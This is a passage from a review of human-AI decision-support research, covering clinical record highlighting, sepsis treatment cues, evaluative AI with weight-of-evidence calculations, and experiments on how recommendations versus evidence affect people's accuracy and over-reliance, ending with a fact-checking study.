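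*Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Prototype* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2015) describes the first version of a system that highlights relevant laboratory tests in patients' records. One physician, who was also one of the researchers, selected the relevant tests for 59 patients. Models trained on these selections had an average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.73. They predicted well when liver tests would be relevant but did no better than chance for potassium or calcium. When four intensive care physicians tried the system, some worried that relying on the highlighted items would make doctors miss important details elsewhere in the record.

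King, Cooper and colleagues (2019) then trained the system on more data and tested that worry in *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information*. Eleven intensive care physicians reviewed 178 past cases of acute kidney or respiratory failure. For each case, a physician studied the patient's history, saw another 24 hours of data, and prepared to present the patient at morning rounds, the team's daily review of its patients. The physician then ticked every item relevant to the presentation.

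The researchers modeled each item separately. The glucose model, for instance, predicts whether a physician would tick glucose for a given patient. Its inputs include the diagnosis, the patient's age, current drugs, and summaries of every test, such as the latest, highest and lowest values and the recent trend. Judging items one at a time is simpler than looking for the most useful combination, but only 80 of the 865 possible items had enough examples to train a model, and only 25 of those models were accurate enough to use.

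Twelve physicians, five of whom had also helped with the training data, tested the system on 18 new patients. Each patient's record contained about 109 items, of which the software highlighted about 15. Physicians considered 52% of the highlighted items relevant, compared with 15% of items picked at random. The highlights included 77% of the relevant items for which the software had a model, but only 43% of all relevant items. An item without a highlight might therefore be unimportant, or the software might have no model for it. The pathologists in Gu and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with the unmarked parts of a slide.

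The test compared three versions of the record, with 72 case reviews for each.

| Version | Average preparation time |
|---|---|
| Full record, no highlights | 140 seconds |
| Full record, relevant items in orange boxes | 146 seconds |
| Highlighted items only, the rest hidden | 115 seconds |

Adding boxes to the full record saved no time, perhaps because physicians still read everything else. Hiding the other items saved about 25 seconds compared with the ordinary record, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09, significant only under the study's threshold of 0.1).

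Physicians who had worked with only the highlighted items then saw the full record and could revise their presentations. In 13 of the 72 reviews (18%), they made a change that they said would have a major impact on the patient's care. That is a serious drawback for a saving of 25 seconds. However, the physicians rated their own revisions, and those who had started with the full record didn't get a second look at it. Some of them would probably have found important omissions too, so the 18% can't all be attributed to the highlighting. King and colleagues say they hid the rest of the record only for the experiment and don't expect a working system to hide information completely.

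The boxes on the full record could still have improved the physicians' presentations without saving time. The researchers recorded the presentations but didn't have other clinicians grade them.

### Learning from where physicians look

Physicians won't tick boxes for every patient in a working hospital, so the system needs an easier source of training data. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2020) used a cheap eye tracker designed for computer games. They counted an item as relevant if the physician looked at it for at least a quarter of a second. They compared 68 models trained on these data with 68 trained on the ticked boxes from the same 134 cases.

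The two kinds of model performed about equally overall, and both performed poorly. About 40% of the models of each kind scored below 0.5 on new cases, which is worse than guessing, so the finding mainly shows that the eye-tracking models were no worse than a rather weak alternative. King and colleagues attribute the poor scores to small training sets. Many items had only a few positive examples, so more data could plausibly improve the results.

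Even with more data, a system trained on physicians' habits learns what they usually look at, which may differ from what they ought to look at. If most of them overlook a useful test, the software will learn to leave it unmarked. In the prototype study, King and colleagues suggest training mainly on experienced physicians so that newer ones can benefit from their habits. That could help novices, but the software still couldn't highlight information that the experts also miss.

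### Eight kinds of cue for treating sepsis

The record software predicts what a doctor will want to read, without recommending a treatment. In a 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues examined how several kinds of information affect the treatment of sepsis. Doctors must balance intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and guidelines leave many of these choices to the doctor.

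The researchers first accompanied six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed clinicians about difficult cases. They then asked 25 physicians training as specialists to think aloud while treating four complicated patients, using real but anonymous records. Each physician had AI help with three of the four patients. The displays combined eight kinds of cue, all drawn from similar past cases. Only one of the eight presented a plan as the best one.

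| Cue | What the physician saw | Main effects on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | Features the patient shared with similar cases | None that the researchers observed |
| Unusual features | Features that set the patient apart | A closer look at conflicting signs |
| Risk score | Chance of dying or of needing vasopressors | A moderate score encouraged small trial treatments; a high or low one could confirm a plan |
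| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients did better or worse on a given plan | A difference helped physicians choose; no difference reassured them that several plans were acceptable |
| Popularity of a plan | How often similar patients received it | A rare plan raised doubts; a common one gave reassurance |
| Consensus | Whether most similar patients received the same plan | Agreement steered the choice; disagreement showed that there was no single right answer |
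| Mention of a plan | The name of a treatment option | Brought an overlooked option to mind |
| Recommended plan | The plan that looked best by outcomes or popularity | Physicians accepted it, adapted it, or explained why they rejected it |

A flag can affect a decision indirectly, by prompting physicians to look for more evidence. In one case, the display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease as unusual, which might be a reason to give her less fluid. But her notes mentioned that a recent heart scan had found no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence, concluded that the problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. The flag made the physicians more willing to give fluid, even though the AI's own data favoured giving none.

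Merely mentioning an option could also influence physicians. All the AI displays for a man in his seventies mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one, 12 considered giving him diuretics and nine did so, while only one of the six without AI considered it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison group was tiny and six of the 19 saw a display that recommended a treatment outright. The effect of a mention alone would be worth testing properly, because designers of highlighting displays have to choose which options to mention.

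Some cues worked by surprising people. One physician was puzzled by data that favoured stopping both fluids and vasopressors, then thought the explanation might be a sedative lowering the patient's blood pressure. The physician still gave some fluid, but planned to stop treatment if the patient improved.

### When physicians wanted help

Physicians saw little use for cues in routine decisions. Guidelines already tell them to start antibiotics and fluids quickly when they suspect sepsis, so they wanted the AI only to confirm that they were following them. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment from a patient who is improving. A clinician in one specialised unit called it "an evidence-free zone", with little evidence to guide care.

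Several physicians wanted to form their own impression before the software pointed out unusual features, and thought such cues would be most useful later, if the patient failed to improve. They also disliked reading about treatments they would never consider. Physicians disagreed about which outcome the software should predict. One thought it should obviously be the risk of death, while another thought more about how to get patients off vasopressors.

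In complicated cases, the physicians most wanted what one of them called "true data", meaning concrete figures on what happened to similar patients. Such figures are easier to interpret than an opaque recommendation, but they can mislead. Doctors tend to withhold vasopressors from less ill patients, who are more likely to survive with or without the drugs. A display that compares survival between plans can therefore make doing nothing look like the best treatment. Comparing similar patients reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a record leaves out much of what the doctor saw at the bedside. This might explain why the data favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors to two of the patients, a plan that many of the physicians rejected.

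### Influence instead of acceptance

Sivaraman and colleagues think it is too narrow to ask only whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. In their earlier study of sepsis recommendations, the 24 clinicians often followed part of a recommendation and changed or postponed the rest, which the researchers called negotiation. Cues like the valve flag contain no recommendation to accept or reject. A researcher who counted agreement with the AI would record the physicians' decision to give more fluid as a rejection and miss that the flag had influenced it.

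They therefore propose studying how each piece of information influences a person's reasoning. In the 2026 study, they identified eleven patterns of influence, including second-guessing a plan, resolving a contradiction and adapting a recommendation. A designer could start from a common fault in doctors' reasoning, such as failing to consider alternatives, and choose a cue that tends to counter it.

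This approach may also help explain why studies of AI explanations disagree, since on this view they compared different information under the same labels. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, a box on the film worked better than a similar earlier image when the AI was right, but another study found that examples worked better than lists of features. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that the box drew the eye to one region, while the list gave every feature equal prominence. The X-ray experiment also showed only one earlier image, while the other study showed several examples and whether the AI had been right about each.

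But a cue can influence a doctor without improving the decision. The pattern of second-guessing is the same whether the cue makes the doctor reconsider a good plan or a bad one. The older approach at least counts mistakes, and any replacement still needs a way to tell helpful influence from harmful.

The think-aloud study couldn't show whether the cues improved physicians' decisions, because nobody treated the patients according to those decisions and there was no agreed right answer to compare them with. Only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient, and most displays contained several cues, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one cue. Thinking aloud may itself make people more careful, and it misses influences they don't notice. Physicians often said that they agreed with a cue but that it hadn't affected them, and the researchers accepted these reports.

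Sivaraman and colleagues did not try to measure whether the cues improved decisions. They suggest that future experiments remove cues one at a time from the same system to see which ones help. For sepsis, that would probably mean comparing patient outcomes, which would take far more than the 25 physicians and four past cases in their study.

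## Do people decide better with evidence for and against than with a recommendation?

Researchers need tasks with known right answers to find out whether information improves decisions or only influences them. Several have used such tasks to test evaluative AI, in which software supplies evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering. In one experiment, people decided better with this evidence than with a recommendation. In another, there was no difference, and in a third, the better design depended on how accurate the AI was.

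### The argument for evaluative AI

Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always names the decision that seems right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose to do and offers points for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, yet most AI decision aids work the way Bluster does.

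Miller's main objection to recommendations is that they give little help to someone who doubts them. Suppose the software suggests melanoma and a doctor suspects a harmless growth. The usual explanation lists reasons for melanoma and perhaps reasons against a harmless growth, but leaves out the evidence for a harmless growth. The doctor can accept or reject the answer but gets no help in comparing the two diagnoses. Miller thinks this encourages fixation, which means looking for evidence about one hypothesis and neglecting the others. People over-rely on the AI when they fixate on its answer and under-rely on it when they fixate on their own.

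The rest of the argument comes from research on experts. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence on each. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Software that finds such evidence on request would fit this way of working.

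Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. He also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading an answer. These concerns remain even though the audience preferred Prudence, because people may like a design in the abstract and dislike using it. In experiments that Miller cites, participants preferred the designs that didn't reduce over-reliance to the ones that did.

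### Calculating the weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into working software with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis and a single finding, the formula is:

weight of evidence = ln [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(finding if it is false) ]

Suppose a doctor is considering the hypothesis that a patient has pneumonia. One finding appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. The finding is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. A weight of zero means that the finding is equally probable either way, so it doesn't change how likely the hypothesis is.

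The weight shows how far the finding should move the doctor's opinion, but the resulting probability also depends on the doctor's initial estimate. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds after the finding equals the logarithm of the odds before it plus the weight. If the doctor first put the chance of pneumonia at 30%, the odds were 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, and their logarithm was −0.85. Adding the weight of 1.10 gives 0.25, which corresponds to odds of about 1.29 and a probability of about 56%.

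The weight of each further finding is added to the total. If another finding appears in 30% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of those without, its weight is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The two weights sum to 0.41, and the probability falls to about 39%. A doctor can therefore see each finding's contribution and their combined effect. Le and colleagues also sort the weights into seven grades, from decisive evidence against a hypothesis to decisive evidence for it.

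Adding the weights is exact only if the findings are independent, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. Suppose the record lists the same fever twice under different names. Software that added a weight of 1.10 for each entry would raise the 30% chance to 79% instead of the correct 56%. Le and colleagues used a simple model that assumes independence, but their method can work with other models.

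A display of weights can also mislead someone who forgets how likely the disease was to begin with. If only 1% of similar patients have a disease, a finding with a weight of 1.10 raises the chance to just 3%, but it looks as strong on the screen as it did for pneumonia. A weight that is correct on average may also be irrelevant to a particular case. Le and colleagues give the example of software that treats dense hair in a photograph of skin as evidence about cancer. A doctor who knows the hair is irrelevant can ignore its weight, and allowing this kind of correction is a major reason to show the findings separately.

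A simple sum of weights can't represent chains of reasoning, such as a positive virus test that supports a diagnosis of viral pneumonia, which supports giving antiviral drugs. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a network of arguments that support or attack each other. Users could challenge any finding or link in the network, and the software would rank the hypotheses by their calculated strength. In one invented case, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each score 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not as a final decision, but a user could easily take the top item as a recommendation.

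### House prices

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. They divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each seemed. One group saw the AI's answer with the weights of evidence for that answer. Another saw the weights for all three prices but no answer. The last group saw only the weights for the AI's answer, without being told which price that was.

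| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence on all three prices | Evidence on a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0.295 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 53% | 54% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 24% | 41% |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.1 min | 18.6 min |

People who saw evidence on all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups and took no longer. They over-relied on the AI much less, and under-relied on it slightly more, than people who saw its answer. This is the best experimental support for evaluative AI so far.

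The improvement was modest, however. By the formula Le and colleagues used, a person who always gave the chosen price 50 points would score 0.25, better than any group did. The task was hard partly because the researchers had selected houses so that the AI was wrong on six of the 12, which also gives a large advantage to a design that protects people from the AI's wrong answers.

The error rates suggest how the designs would compare if the AI were more accurate. Le and colleagues' formula for over-reliance counts every wrong answer on houses the AI got wrong, so their rates imply that people with evidence on all three prices were right on about 47% of those houses, compared with 26% for people who saw a recommendation, a gain of 20.6 percentage points. On houses the AI got right, people with evidence were right 76% of the time, compared with 82% for people who saw a recommendation, a loss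 of 6.6 points. If these rates held, the two designs would do equally well with an AI that was right about 76% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people who saw a recommendation would be more accurate by about four points.

Even 76% may be too favorable to evaluative AI. Le and colleagues describe over-reliance as making the same decision as the AI when it was wrong. If they also calculated it that way, some of the people who avoided the AI's wrong price must have chosen the other wrong price, so the gain in correct answers was probably smaller. If the gain was half as large, the two designs would perform equally well at about 61%. The rates would also change in practice, since people would presumably trust a better AI more.

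Evidence worked badly when people weren't told which price it referred to. It reduced over-reliance as much as evidence on all three prices did, but under-reliance rose to 41% and the Brier score was no better than with a recommendation. To learn why, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. People who didn't know which price the evidence referred to often ignored it and used the facts about the house. On 10 of the 12 houses, people with evidence on all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. A design that highlights evidence without recommending an answer therefore also needs to tell people which answer the evidence refers to.

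### When the evidence itself is misleading

An AI that would recommend the wrong answer will often present evidence that favours the wrong answer too. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the true price was high. The display didn't name an answer, but it had much the same effect as a recommendation because all the evidence it showed favoured medium.

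For another house, the evidence for a low price was about as strong as for a medium one. Participants noticed this and turned to the facts about the house or said they were unsure. "Both medium or low could be viable", one wrote. A single recommendation would have hidden how close the two options were. Evidence on all the options therefore helps most when the AI's mistakes come with visibly mixed evidence, and offers much less protection when the AI is confidently wrong, as it was for three of the 12 houses.

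The 53% over-reliance rate includes people who would have misjudged the house without AI. No group judged the houses without AI, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the evidence caused, or whether people did better with the evidence than they would have without AI.

### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included a group without AI. The 375 participants, all from Germany, each saw 20 facts about four people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. Kornowicz used few judgements and a large bonus to imitate the infrequent, important decisions that Miller has in mind.

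| Help from the AI | People | Brier score | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Its probability only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always shown | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that could request evidence, which represented evaluative AI, had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four judgements, so the scores were noisy, and Kornowicz had planned the sample size to detect medium-sized effects. The study could have missed a benefit as small as the one in the house-price experiment. However, every group with access to evidence was significantly slower than the group without AI.

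Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 (63%) opened all of it on every judgement. Those who could request evidence did worse as a group than those who always saw it, perhaps partly because some left evidence unopened. They also did worse on average than the group without AI. Unopened evidence can't explain that, because people who left it closed were in the same position as those without AI. The most likely explanations are chance and evidence that misled the people who read it.

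Showing people evidence may also fail to keep them thinking for themselves. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the people they had judged. In the groups with AI, 51% to 66% did, and showing evidence without a probability made no visible difference. Kornowicz suspects that people left part of the thinking to the AI. But some may have considered facts about the people and written a short answer that described only the AI's contribution.

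### News stories

In Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Recommender* (2024), 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this correctly about 80% of the time without help. The AI was right on 90% of the items for half the groups and 65% for the others, and participants knew roughly how accurate it was. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's help and could change their answer.

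Some participants saw a recommended category and the words in the text that counted for and against it. Others had an "analyser", which highlighted words for and against each category. It also marked the two categories that the AI rated most likely, which narrowed the choice. A third version, the "devil's advocate", suggested an alternative to the participant's own choice and highlighted only words that counted against that choice, even if the AI had predicted the same category.

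When the AI was right 90% of the time, people with a recommendation were significantly more accurate than people with either of the other displays. When the AI was right 65% of the time, people with the analyser were the most accurate on average, but they were significantly more accurate only than people with the devil's advocate. The analyser also significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the recommendation. People said they were more willing to keep working with the analyser, but they were reluctant to use the devil's advocate regardless of the AI's accuracy.

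Each group had only a little over 20 people. The more accurate AI was wrong on just two of the 20 items, so the over-reliance figures for those groups are based on very few mistakes. Still, the overall pattern fits the calculation from the house-price experiment, in which recommendations begin to lead to better decisions than evidence at some level of AI accuracy no higher than 76%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the software recommend a decision when the AI is confident in its answer and only analyse the options when it isn't. This seems sensible if confidence tracks accuracy, but the software would present confident mistakes, which are the most dangerous, as recommendations. Users would also soon learn that an analysis meant low confidence.

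### Why the results differ

| | Possible answers | AI accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Three prices | 50% | Evidence on all options beat a recommendation |
| Kornowicz | Above or below the median | 75% | No significant difference |
| Ma and colleagues, weaker AI | Three categories | 65% | Analysing the options reduced over-reliance |
| Ma and colleagues, stronger AI | Three categories | 90% | A recommendation gave higher accuracy |

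The AI's accuracy explains much of the pattern. If the AI is very accurate, people benefit from its recommendation even when they accept it without thought, and weighing the evidence themselves can lead them to a worse answer. Weighing the evidence is more useful with a less accurate AI because it lets people avoid the AI's mistakes. The AI in the income experiment was right for 15 of 20 people, close to the accuracy at which the two approaches would be expected to do equally well, based on the house-price results. That may be a coincidence, since the tasks were so different.

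The AI's accuracy matters relative to the person's. The weaker AI in the news experiment was clearly worse than the readers, so they had little reason to follow it. In the income experiment, the AI's Brier score was 0.178, only slightly better than the 0.200 that people achieved without it. No display could have helped them much unless they could combine their own knowledge with the AI's.

The number of options probably matters too. When a question has only two possible answers, showing evidence differs little from making a recommendation, because evidence against one answer also supports the other. Participants in the income experiment could roughly infer the AI's prediction by comparing the two sides. With three prices or seven skin diagnoses, evidence on every option shows details that a single recommendation leaves out, such as a close runner-up.

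People also have to understand the evidence and look at it. Kornowicz added written descriptions after finding in a pretest that people struggled with bar charts like those in the house-price experiment. That earlier experiment showed people some of the evidence from the start, whereas the group that represented evaluative AI in the income experiment had to click to see any. Letting people choose what to examine gives them the control that Miller wants, but some of them won't look at any evidence.

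Evidence seems most useful to someone who is undecided. In their earlier think-aloud study of sepsis, Sivaraman and colleagues saw physicians reason most deeply when they had several plausible plans in mind and used the AI to choose between them. Someone who is sure that a story about an election belongs under politics doesn't need evidence about whether it belongs under entertainment.

People benefit more from reasons they can check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with an AI that was right on 60% of questions. On verbal logic questions from an American law school admission test, people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when a language model also gave reasons for it. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes when given reasons, compared with 27.5% without them.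 On visual puzzles, reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because it is harder to check a written account of a pattern against a picture than to check a verbal argument line by line. Every AI display in these experiments included an answer, so the results do not show whether people would decide better without a recommendation.

### Learning from an explanation without an answer

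The AI's help may also affect what people know afterwards. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions for each fact. One tested whether they already knew it, one came with the AI's help, and one tested whether they had learned it.

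In an experiment with 251 people, a recommendation with an explanation led to better choices on the questions where the AI helped, but to no detectable learning. The same happened in an experiment with 268 people who answered before they saw the recommendation and explanation. Another 221 people saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better choices and also learned. A repeat with 300 people gave the same result.

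Gajos and Mamykina infer that people think harder about an explanation when they need it to reach an answer. They cite a similar finding about navigation. People using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without arrows for each turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows. If the same applied to doctors, highlighting might help them keep skills they could lose by following recommendations.

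However, the explanations here left very little to work out. Someone who reads that avocados are high in fat and sees avocado in one of two meals practically has the answer. People in the house-price experiment had to guess what the evidence referred to, which probably explains why a similar design failed there. The AI in the nutrition experiments was also always right, although participants were told it sometimes made mistakes. People who learn from a wrong explanation might repeat the error in later decisions made without AI. The final questions came in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether the learning lasted.

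### Versions for clinicians

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) turned Miller's skin-lesion screen into a working web application, described in *Visual Evaluative AI*. The user uploads a close-up image of a skin lesion, picks one of seven diagnoses and sees evidence for and against it. The software marks each relevant feature on the image, shows five other images with the same feature, and gives the feature's weight of evidence. One version uses feature names that a dermatologist would recognise, such as "regular pigmentation". The other finds its own features and only numbers them, so the user has to work out what the images for each feature have in common.

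On 140 test images, the software classified lesions about as accurately as the ordinary neural networks it was built on. It needed only seven or eight features to reach that accuracy, so the evidence can be short. But the researchers didn't test the software with clinicians, so nobody yet knows whether dermatologists would diagnose better with it, or how they would interpret a feature that has only a number.

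Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a study of medical students and clinicians that was still collecting data. Participants see two competing diagnoses, each with persuasive reasons, and have to judge between them. Some get both diagnoses from one system, while others get each diagnosis from a separate system. The study also measures whether clinicians feel the decision is their own. Everyone first completes five cases with an ordinary recommendation, so any improvement on the later cases could be partly due to practice.

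*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tests a design for chest X-rays that comes close to evaluative AI but still names a diagnosis. The design shows physicians the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of it, so they can check the diagnosis by comparing these with the patient's X-ray. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 X-rays with different kinds of help. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

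| Help from the AI | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples worked best. But accuracy was only five points higher with examples than with the diagnosis alone when the AI was right, and no higher when it was wrong. The confidence intervals also overlap widely. Most of the improvement came from the diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses didn't lower accuracy, but as in the dermatology experiment, it was already low and had little room to fall. To test the examples as highlighting, the researchers would have to show examples for several diagnoses without saying which one the AI predicted.

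For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the developers of software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. In a test closer to everyday practice, three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital used the software on nine infants over 18 months. The clinicians saw the estimate only after they had decided on further treatment.

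When the software estimated a 1% risk for an infant who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what in the video had led to that estimate. The developers had expected questions about how the software worked. They had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same movement. The developers therefore added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk. In one video, the clinicians found a clenched fist in one of these parts. They knew that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.

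For another infant, the software estimated a 76% risk where the clinicians had seen little cause for concern. One clinician asked, "What did I miss?", then watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. The graph pointed to moments worth a second look, much as a marked region does on an image. But the overall score probably prompted that second look, so this case isn't evidence for leaving the score out. With so few infants and no later diagnoses to compare with, the study also can't show whether the closer monitoring was justified.

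### A trial with critical care physicians

The largest test with clinicians offers little support for designs that withhold a recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for up to six complicated sepsis patients (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Some physicians saw the one treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. Others saw two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one randomly chosen patient without AI.

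| Help from the AI | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown one recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. They also did better on average than physicians shown options to consider or those without AI, but these differences could be due to chance. None of the three displays was significantly better than no AI.

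This result is surprising because the recommendations were poor. In records of 6,928 other patients, the AI's choices had looked better overall than the original doctors' choices, but not for the most complicated patients. The experiment used similarly complicated cases, and the recommended treatment was one of the best in less than a third of them. The house-price and news experiments suggest that physicians should have done better with a less prescriptive display.

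Physicians did rely on the recommendation to some extent, choosing exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same drug with a different amount of fluid. These nearby treatments were far more likely to be among the best than ones further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient and adapt the plan. Only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, but five of them were in the group with one recommendation.

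Comparing the physicians' 56.3% with the 31.8% from always following the AI overstates their achievement. They chose well 47.1% of the time without any help, so much of the difference came from what they already knew.

Physicians shown a list of treatments to consider usually chose from it more often than physicians without AI did, whether the list was good or bad. Some found it frustrating to see opposite treatments presented with similar confidence. When a list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, physicians tended to avoid it, and 23 of them said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid. Physicians therefore still over-relied on the AI when it didn't recommend a single treatment.

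However, the trial tested shortlists in which the AI chose the treatments to mention. In Miller's full proposal, evaluative AI, the physician would pick a plan and ask for evidence about it. Sepsis treatment also suits recommendations unusually well, because a doctor can improve a poor plan by adjusting a dose. Evidence on the alternatives might help more with diagnosis, where a doctor given a wrong answer, such as melanoma, has to consider a different disease.

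## What helps people check the facts in AI-written text?

Chatbots write fluent sentences that are sometimes false, and checking them takes time. Software can help by searching for sources, quoting the relevant lines, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. People can often settle the question from a good quotation, so fact-checking is a convenient way to test which of these steps they need from the software. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), separating the parts of an AI's output more finely than most researchers have.

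### How the DeepMind study worked

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, and copied the most relevant passages word for word. Then it reasoned about each claim and judged the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim was. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the most common judgement as the AI's answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that answer. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs produced "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

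The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no assistant, were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these 280 sentences and the AI decide the other 1,638 gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

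The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with those hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. They formed ten groups with an average of 72 raters each:

- One group had no assistant.
- One saw the AI's search queries and results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected. This is evidence-only assistance, meaning the material an AI gathered without its reasoning, judgement or confidence.
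- Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, judgements and confidence. The reasoning always came with the evidence.
- One saw a "debate", with one full fact-check concluding that the sentence was accurate and another concluding that it was not.

All the raters could still search the web themselves, and those with an assistant saw warnings that it might mislead them.

### Evidence without the verdict

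The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences.

| Shown to raters | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

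The 45% was estimated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and only 67.3% is consistent with the breakdown into sentences the AI got right and sentences it got wrong.

Evidence-only assistance was the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse on the AI's mistakes than people do without help, and they found none with evidence alone. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than if they had tossed a coin. A bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't prevent this. Raters who saw only a judgement, or reasoning without a judgement, also did somewhat worse on the AI's mistakes, but those drops could be due to chance.

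The overall gain from evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. It was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a significant gain by chance. Evidence was not significantly better than most of the displays that included reasoning or judgements. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

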